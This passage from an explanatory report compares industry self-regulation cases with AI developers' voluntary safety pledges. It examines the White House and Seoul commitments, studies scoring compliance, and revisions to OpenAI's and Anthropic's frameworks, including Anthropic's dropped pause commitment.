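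Another objection is that INPO's evaluations are secret. INPO's defenders argue that employees speak more freely when their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that executives accept harsher grades in private. This is plausible, and the US military also restricts some reports so that people will come forward. But people who live near a reactor can't find out what grade it received, and independent researchers can't check whether low grades predict trouble. Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution came to light only because federal law made chemical companies publish their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

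### Shared exposure was not enough

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both knew that an accident at one company could hurt the rest of its industry. That risk led each industry to create a program to regulate itself, but it didn't make members of the chemical program, Responsible Care, reduce their pollution. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders," people who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. INPO, the nuclear program, had knowledgeable inspectors and the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Responsible Care had neither in its first decade, and the auditors it later hired had no comparable power behind them.

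The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, which made it easier to notice one that wasn't doing its part. Government regulation limited competition among utilities, so a utility that spent heavily on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to one that didn't, a protection chemical companies lacked. Copying INPO's inspections might therefore achieve much less in an industry with many fierce competitors.

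The two programs also tried to prevent different things, which weakens the contrast between them. INPO is well regarded for preventing accidents, while Responsible Care's poor reputation comes mostly from studies of routine pollution. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents somewhat in its early years, even without outside inspectors or expulsions. Companies may need less enforcement to keep promises that protect them from their own disasters than to keep promises that mainly protect other people.

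## What separates changed behavior from paper compliance

The table compares these cases on several points, including whether a promise also protects the people who make it. The chemical and nuclear programs have separate rows because they were enforced so differently. Several entries are judgments that another reader of the same evidence might dispute.

| Case | Independent measure of outcomes? | Who judged breaches | Sanction | Conflict with ordinary rewards | Leaders subject to the rules? | Did behavior change, and did it last? |
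|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Honour | Yes, but no survey between 2018 and 2022 | Commanders and military police | Charges in 10 of 46 sampled cases | High: complaints threatened careers and units' reputations | On paper | No lasting fall in assaults |
| US military | Partly: the department's own confidential surveys | Commanders, then independent military prosecutors | Court-martial charges in 33% of cases in 2015, 10% in 2025 | High: promotion depended on operations | On paper | Recent fall, partly doubtful |
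| De-escalation training | No: departments' own reports | Supervisors, who seldom followed up | Ordinary discipline | Low: avoiding a fight can protect officers too | Hardly relevant | Less force, for at least 18 months in Indianapolis |
| Police under court order | Sometimes | A judge, advised by a monitor | Longer oversight | Moderate | Yes | Less serious force in Los Angeles, little known about later years |
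| Harassment and diversity programs | Yes for promotions, no for harassment | The employer, with judges often deferring | Harassers seldom removed | Moderate: managers had other targets | On paper | Small gains from committees and diversity staff |
| Wells Fargo | Not until outsiders intervened | The bank, then the Federal Reserve | Dismissals, then a cap on growth | Severe: sales goals encouraged cheating | Hardly, until 2016 | Yes, but the cap ended only in 2025 |
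| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Yes: federal emissions data | Companies, later hired auditors | Expulsion, never used | High for pollution, low for accidents | Yes | No cut in pollution, fewer accidents for a time |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Partly: shutdown records | Peer inspectors, backed by a regulator | Higher premiums, possibly closure | Modest: accidents also cost utilities money | Yes | Decades of improvement, cause uncertain |

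No single column in the table explains the outcomes in the last one. Outsiders measured pollution from chemical companies and sexual assault in the Canadian military, but neither Responsible Care nor the military's program reduced the harm. Good data let people see the failure, but somebody with power still had to act on it. Chief executives personally signed Responsible Care's assessments, and that didn't reduce pollution either.

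The clearest improvements followed two patterns. Sometimes the new behavior demanded little of the people who had to adopt it, or protected them, as with de-escalation and preventing chemical accidents. In other cases, as in Los Angeles, at Wells Fargo and in nuclear power, an outsider could judge the institution and impose consequences it couldn't easily avoid. Diversity committees don't quite fit either pattern, because they added an insider whose job was to pursue the goal.

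This pattern comes from eight cases, which researchers could study only because someone had collected the data. With so few cases and so many variables, almost any sensible theory of reform would find some support.

### Louisville and other awkward cases

Louisville's police department had no outside monitor when it trained its officers in de-escalation, and nobody threatened to punish it if use of force stayed the same. Recorded force still fell by 28%. The most likely explanation is that officers had little reason to resist the training, since practices such as keeping a safe distance from an agitated person are also good for the officer.

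The trial's data are less reliable than its design. In March 2023 the Justice Department concluded that Louisville's police had a pattern of using excessive force, and blamed deficient policies, training, supervision and accountability. The findings covered 2016 to 2021, according to Michigan Public (2023), which includes the whole trial. A 28% drop in force is compatible with that pattern, because a department can use less force and still use too much. But the findings also included under-reported incidents, according to Louisville Public Media's *Here's what the DOJ report says about bad practices within LMPD* (2023), and the trial relied on the department's own reports. The government retracted the findings in 2025. Even if they were right, under-reporting would explain a drop that followed the training schedule only if the training itself made officers report less.

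Louisville's result doesn't show that training usually works without enforcement. A review for the Niskanen Center, whose lead author also led the Louisville trial, found eight reasonably rigorous studies of how de-escalation courses affected officers in the field. The studies covered six curricula, and only Louisville's and Chicago's showed evidence of reducing force. Chicago's 16-hour course, taught in four sessions several weeks apart, was followed by 23% less force. Cincinnati wrote its own course based on Louisville's and saw no effect.

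In a trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach, researchers watched hundreds of hours of body-camera footage and found that trained officers communicated better but used force as often as their untrained colleagues. Justin Nix, one of the researchers, points out in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force* that force is rare and depends on much besides communication, including the threat, the other person's behavior and department policy. The officers did what the course taught, so the failure was means–ends decoupling rather than disobedience.

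Rules that make conduct visible have a longer track record. The Niskanen Center review cites studies showing fewer police shootings in departments that require officers to document each time they point a gun at someone. Better-run departments may be more likely to adopt such a rule, so the rule may not explain all of the difference.

### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested which circumstances made a facility's commitment to regulate itself more likely to lead to better compliance practices and results. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

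Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Surveillance raises the chance of getting caught, and a company that spends money on compliance is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to do the same. Regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, but they probably watch the worst facilities most, which would tend to make surveillance look less effective than it is.

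More surprisingly, facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel think enforcement can either support or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A simpler possibility is that a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Either way, a pledge made to head off a particular law or lawsuit deserves less trust than one made under general scrutiny.

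Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, which is discouraging for efforts to reform struggling companies through self-regulation. The finding fits the record of Responsible Care, which attracted unusually dirty firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

Another study casts some doubt on how much inspectors can achieve. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency, under a policy designed to encourage this, with 551 that the authorities had caught. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to come forward. Companies also tended to disclose paperwork violations more than illegal emissions, which suggests that they can be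 quite selective about what they volunteer. These results don't contradict Short and Toffel's, which concern who improves after making a commitment rather than who confesses.

### A condition for keeping a promise

Much of this evidence fits a simple condition, adapted from the economist Gary Becker's analysis of crime, first published in 1968 and reprinted in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). An institution is likely to keep a promise when

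C < p(S + R)

An institution that keeps its promise loses C for certain. If it breaks the promise, there is a probability p that someone detects and punishes the breach. It then faces a sanction S, such as a fine, and other losses R, such as customers, staff or political goodwill. Otherwise it loses nothing, so the expected loss from breaking the promise is p(S + R). An institution that cares only about expected losses picks the option with the smaller expected loss.

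In an invented example, an AI developer promises to test every new model for eight weeks before releasing it, and the delay costs $60 million in lost sales. If the company skipped the tests and the public found out, the company would pay a $20 million fine for deceiving customers and lose $280 million in business.

| Situation | C | p | S + R | p(S + R) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
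| Nobody checks | $60 million | 5% | $300 million | $15 million | Breaks the promise |
| An outside auditor checks | $60 million | 30% | $300 million | $90 million | Keeps it |
| Nobody checks, but the fine is $1 billion | $60 million | 5% | $1.28 billion | $64 million | Just keeps it |
| An auditor checks, but a rival is about to release a better model | $150 million | 30% | $300 million | $90 million | Breaks it |

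In the last row, the company's leaders may be just as sincere as before, but keeping their promise now requires them to give up more, and the auditor who was enough to hold them to it last year no longer is.

Research on crime suggests that an auditor deters misconduct better than a huge fine, even when the arithmetic makes them look nearly equal. The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, young people face much harsher punishment from the day they turn 18, yet one careful study found no detectable drop in offending at that age. In an experiment with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the jail time would be short. A review by the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first,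 its speed second and its severity last, though Nagin notes that researchers have studied speed far less. These are mostly studies of individuals, and a company with a legal department may weigh a large fine more carefully than a teenager weighs a prison sentence.

R can be much larger than S, depending on who gets hurt. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of firms penalized by British financial regulators. Britain suits this kind of study because the market learns everything, including the full penalty, from a single announcement. The firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. But these losses occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not third parties.

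That is a serious problem for promises meant to protect the public. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. A catastrophe would surely damage the company anyway, but a skipped safety test that harmed nobody might do it very little damage.

Customers can supply some of the pressure. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply with international management standards. Their choice depended on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from customers. It also depended on the firms' capabilities, which the formula omits, even though a company may want to keep a promise and not know how.

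### What the formula leaves out

People also keep promises because they think they should. An engineer may refuse to sign off on an unsafe system even if nobody would find out, and a founder may give up revenue out of conviction. Professional norms work in a similar way, and INPO's inspectors would probably have been embarrassed to approve sloppy work. One could count guilt and embarrassment as part of R, but then any kept promise would fit the formula, and it couldn't be used to predict which promises people will keep.

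The formula also treats a company as one person weighing the consequences, so it misses that a large penalty for the company can have little effect on whoever makes the decision. At Wells Fargo, the sales goals benefited managers who could expect to keep their jobs, while branch employees took most of the punishment.

Outsiders rarely know C, p or R, and it is easy to choose values after the fact that fit whatever happened. So the condition is more useful for predicting whether compliance will rise or fall. If a promise becomes more expensive to keep while scrutiny stays the same, companies should keep it less often.

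### How AI pledges differ from conduct campaigns

A conduct campaign mostly tells subordinates how to behave, while a developer's pledge mainly binds the leaders who made it, because they decide whether to release a model. Those leaders don't need to pass the message through ten ranks or teach it to 36,000 police officers. Poor training and confused orders explain a good deal of what went wrong in Canada, but they should matter less for a developer's pledge.

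Nobody inside an AI company has authority over its leaders, except perhaps a board, and the leaders can also rewrite the safety pledge. A soldier can't change the military's rules on assault, and a Wells Fargo banker couldn't amend the ethics code, so those who broke the rules had to hide it. An AI company's leaders can publish a weaker safety framework whenever they need one, then comply with it fully. Counting only breaches will miss this. Open revision is sometimes reasonable, since early frameworks are partly guesswork, but like decoupling, it can also let a company keep a pledge without changing its behavior.

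AI pledges are easier to monitor in some ways because few companies build the most advanced models. A laggard stands out more than it would among the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied. The important decisions also involve far fewer people than a campaign to change an army's daily conduct.

Staff motivation could help too. Some people work at AI companies because they worry about the technology's dangers. Unlike soldiers, they can usually quit and find another job, so a company that breaks its word may lose employees or see them go public. But employees can object only to what they know about, and those who own shares have a financial reason to stay quiet.

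Competition pushes AI developers toward paper compliance. Unlike the nuclear utilities, an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to a company that doesn't, so how much it loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do. A joint pledge can reduce that loss if everyone keeps it, but each company then gains by being the first to break it.

AI pledges are also harder to judge by results, partly because the worst harms haven't happened. In addition, a commitment to pause requires no sacrifice from a developer until a model reaches the stated level of danger, so years of apparent compliance may only mean that the promise hasn't been tested.

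The early years of Responsible Care are the closest match to AI developers' safety pledges, since competing companies wrote their own promises, judged themselves and faced no real sanction. Wells Fargo is also close, because its leaders had to choose between a stated principle and growth. INPO is a good model of technical inspection, but its success depended on a regulator that could close a plant. The police decrees are useful mainly for what they suggest about monitors. The training experiments are the least applicable, because a chief executive doesn't need training to understand the company's own pledge. They are more relevant to whether ordinary employees follow security and testing procedures.

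### Five predictions

The cases and the condition lead to five predictions about AI developers' voluntary commitments. The first pledges date from 2023, and much of their record is already public, so predictions that match it are weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be. Stating in advance what would refute each prediction at least makes it harder to reinterpret to fit the results.

1. Companies will meet cheap paper duties first. Publishing a policy or joining a forum costs little, and anyone can see whether it happened. The prediction is wrong if companies carry out expensive promises, such as delaying a release or greatly improving security, as early and as reliably as they publish documents.

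2. Companies will do worst on promises that outsiders cannot check. A fair test has to compare promises of similar cost, because the hidden duties are often the expensive ones as well. The prediction fails if audits, lawsuits or leaks later show that companies kept the hidden promises about as well as the visible ones. Silence about a promise doesn't prove that the company broke it.

3. Companies will loosen capability thresholds, or the duties attached to them, as those thresholds begin to bind. C is close to zero while models are far from a threshold and rises sharply when a valuable model approaches it. The prediction fails if companies generally keep or tighten their rules at that point and accept the cost. It also fails if they weaken distant thresholds just as often, because that would suggest ordinary editing. A company may loosen a threshold because new evidence shows it was too strict,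 so the timing and the published reasons both matter.

4. Costly action will follow visible incidents or pressure from someone with outside power, such as a regulator, a court or a major customer. Incidents raise R, and outside power raises p or S. One company that gives up substantial revenue with no such pressure would show that conviction sometimes matters. If several did so repeatedly, the prediction would be wrong.

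5. Gains will fade when scrutiny ends. The older cases support this least well, because few researchers stayed to measure what happened afterwards. The Canadian auditors' interviews support it, but the reduction in force in Indianapolis counts against it. The prediction fails if companies maintain a practice at the same level, and at real cost, long after the summit, audit or publicity that produced it.

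The prediction about paper duties is a weak test, since honest companies also tend to do the easy things first. The predictions about thresholds and costly action better distinguish the two readings of the AI record. If the pledges themselves influence behavior, at least some companies should keep an expensive promise when nobody forces them to.

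## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges

The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges provide an early test of the first two predictions, that companies meet easy paperwork requirements first and do worst on promises outsiders can't check. Like the early Responsible Care codes, both set almost no standards for results.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The table summarizes the September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model.

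| Commitment | Most specific promise | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test every major new model, with help from independent experts | What result would stop a release |
| Sharing information on risks | Set up or join a forum | Whether to share anything there |
| Protecting weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insider threats | How strong an attacker to withstand |
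| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes | Who qualifies, and how much to pay |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Add a watermark or a record of origin | When |
| Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, including safety tests | When, and what is too sensitive to publish |
| Research on societal risks | "Commit generally" to support safety teams, privacy and children | Any amount |
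| Using AI for society's problems | Support research and education | Any amount |

Promises about particular models applied only to new models more powerful than the company's best so far. The text has no deadlines or penalties, and the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

The Seoul pledge was more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories. Nine had already made the White House commitments. The others were xAI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also reaffirmed most of the White House practices. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February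 7, 2025, three days before the deadline.

Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable, how it would stay below that level, and what it would do if a model reached it. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Each company sets its own thresholds, though, taking advice from governments "as appropriate," and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can change its approach if it publishes the reasons, and it can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but a company that sets its thresholds high enough can keep the promise without giving anything up.

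### How Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 White House signatories had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, citing a source for each score. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports.

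The average score was 52%. (Some passages and an earlier version give 53% or 54%, but the company scores listed in the published paper average 52.5%.) OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. The forum's technical guidance may help its members comply, but they are also large or specialized AI developers with more staff to document what they do.

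Some of the points were easy to earn. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, mainly because half of the companies got full marks for not making models that produce audio or images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that undercut them. Meta got its child-protection point for working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure activity much more than outcomes. We also can't tell from them whether the pledge caused the activity, because there are no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign.

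The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and none met all three. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program for insider risks.

### Silence and noncompliance

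A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had done nothing. Apart from the promised public reports, the companies never agreed to publish proof. They also have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, since those details would help a thief, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency, so it's fair to judge them on what they disclose. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could safely reveal more. Each company can also raise its own score, since it decides what to publish.

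This is a good argument for more disclosure, since a company can say that it has an insider-threat program without explaining how the program works. But a score of zero still isn't evidence of poor security, and some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is best understood as a measure of how little the public knows. The public doesn't know much more now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, still leaves out spending on protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

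Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what would count as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports. They suggest that one such report could come six months after signing and list what each company did that it would not have done without the pledge.

### Counting the Seoul frameworks

It's much easier to check whether a company published a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, listed 12 published frameworks in its March 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia.

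At most ten of the original 16 signatories had therefore published a framework by the February 10 deadline, or nine without xAI's draft. Ten is probably right, because the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave an F to six of the 16 in a report announced on February 19, the same number that had no full framework on METR's list. The group found that ten of the 16 had missed at least part of the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), so several companies that did publish something also fell short. The best grade was Anthropic's B-.

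In December 2025 METR still listed the same 12 companies, though the number of signatories had reached 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of the other six is known to have published one since December, so the count is probably still 12 of 20.

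The 12 frameworks also vary a lot. By METR's count, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight state conditions for halting development. The Seoul pledge called for all three. Cohere's framework has none of them and focuses on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and didn't make clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

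The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that adopted the best practice in any rival's framework for each criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the companies could therefore have promised much more by copying what their rivals had already written.

### xAI's draft

xAI met the February deadline in the narrowest possible sense. The document that xAI (2025) dated February 10 was marked as a draft, and the company expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development." It therefore covered none of the models that xAI was already selling or building. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it as consisting largely of placeholders.

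xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed that date, May 10, as the Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished framework came out on August 20, six months after the Seoul deadline.

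Critics disagree about whether xAI's final safety framework improved on the draft. Model Republic says the final version included a clear risk threshold. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says the biggest change was that xAI dropped the draft's thresholds for test results. The framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025), so xAI was free not to use them.

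The company rewrote the document again on December 30, 2025, and said the new version complied with a California law on advanced AI (xAI, 2025). The following summer, the Future of Life Institute still complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. xAI issued another version, dated June 30, 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

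### What defenders can point to

The best argument for the pledges is that they spread practices that hardly existed in 2023. Developers published the first frontier safety policies in September of that year, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, 12 companies had such policies. All 12 policies describe safeguards for deployed models, and 11 describe protections for model weights. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Critics could now quote these policies to companies that had never explained in public what they would do about a dangerous model.

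The companies' frameworks also gave lawmakers something to copy. The European Union's code of practice and California's law both call for frameworks with thresholds much like those companies had invented, and METR prints the legal texts next to the companies' own words. Stelling and colleagues note that under the California law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Even a badly kept voluntary pledge can be worthwhile if it leads to rules that someone enforces.

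The Future of Life Institute's nine companies allow a crude check on how much signing the Seoul pledge contributed to this. Five of the seven that signed have published a framework, while neither of the two that didn't, Alibaba and DeepSeek, has one. However, both of those are Chinese, and the three Chinese companies that did sign haven't published frameworks either. The institute notes that China relies more on government rules than on companies' public documents, so nationality explains the difference about as well as the pledge does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have kept developing their policies without a summit. The pledge probably mattered most for companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and G42, whose frameworks appeared between METR's two comparisons.

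Copying company practice into law carries the risk Edelman described in civil rights law. If regulators accept whatever framework a developer writes, even a vague one will satisfy the law.

### The first two predictions

The record mostly supports the prediction that companies first meet the duties they can easily satisfy on paper. Wang and colleagues scored one commitment, information sharing, on indicators that ranged from easy to demanding. All 16 companies had joined a forum, and seven belonged to one that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

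Britain had a similar experience after four developers agreed at a 2023 summit to open their systems to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three had not yet given the British institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Companies were slower to keep this promise than the less demanding one to publish a policy.

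The missing paperwork is harder to explain. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories never published a proper framework, though a thin one would have taken little work. Even leading companies were late with reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, which is much the same thing as a system card. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming," but a week later there was still no card. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks after launch. The companies may have been late simply because nobody penalized them for it. Avoiding launch delays is a less convincing explanation, since Google said it had already done the testing. None of this contradicts the prediction, since there's no sign that companies kept demanding promises as reliably as easy ones, but visibility and ease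 were clearly not enough to get even the paperwork done.

The prediction that companies do worst on promises outsiders can't check remains untested. Wang and colleagues scored disclosure, so any promise carried out of public view was almost bound to score badly, whether or not companies kept it. This applies to protecting weights, which is largely hidden and had the lowest score. The second-lowest result they highlight counts against a simple version of the prediction. Bounties for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, and they cost far less than strong security, yet companies averaged just 34% on them and half scored zero.

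A fair test needs evidence that companies don't control, and very little exists. A week after xAI published its August framework, Elon Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. AI Lab Watch argued that this shouldn't have been possible if xAI had the security it claimed. If Musk's account is right, it's a bad sign for xAI, but it covers only one company, and code is not the same as model weights. Neither pledge required an outside auditor to inspect each signatory's security in confidence and publish only whether it met a stated standard. Such an audit would answer the objection that disclosing security details helps thieves.

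## Company promises to pause when a model becomes dangerous

A promise to pause may be the most expensive one an AI developer can make, because keeping it could mean shelving a model that cost a great deal to train. When companies first made these promises, their models were too weak to test them. Then in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that they could no longer confidently say were below their own capability thresholds.

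### From test result to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has a High threshold and a Critical one. In hacking, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A decision to release a model goes through five steps:

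1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how well they work.
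4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since a model that can break into computers is dangerous even if only employees use it. But OpenAI hadn't worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, and the framework required it to "halt further development" until it did. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap in 2025.

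The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. So at both companies, insiders measure the danger, interpret the rules and decide what to do. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the advisory group. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

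### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, traces the clause through the policy's footnotes. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

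The policy's first serious test came in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, wouldn't help novices make biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal.

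Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that sold access to the models had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement. Karnofsky helped invent such policies and works at Anthropic, so his account is not neutral. But it describes in detail how a written promise changed what people in different departments did, and such evidence is rare in this field.

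The safeguards were affordable, however, and Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. On May 14, 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, it revised the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor in its version history (2026). Karnofsky later wrote that stopping skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but it means the company adjusted the standard to what it could do by the deadline.

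Anthropic also disclosed smaller lapses in 2024, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. The revised policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group. It moved more demanding requirements, such as security against state-backed thieves, to the second, and said it couldn't commit to meeting those on its own.

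Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is far ahead.

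In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thought the benefits of its models, including some used only inside the company, justified their risks. It also published a list of safety goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. One was to build a system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work, but the result suggests that a company can take a nonbinding goal seriously.

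Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the pause commitment. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," as Futurism reported, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed stronger competition, along with a lack of effective regulation.

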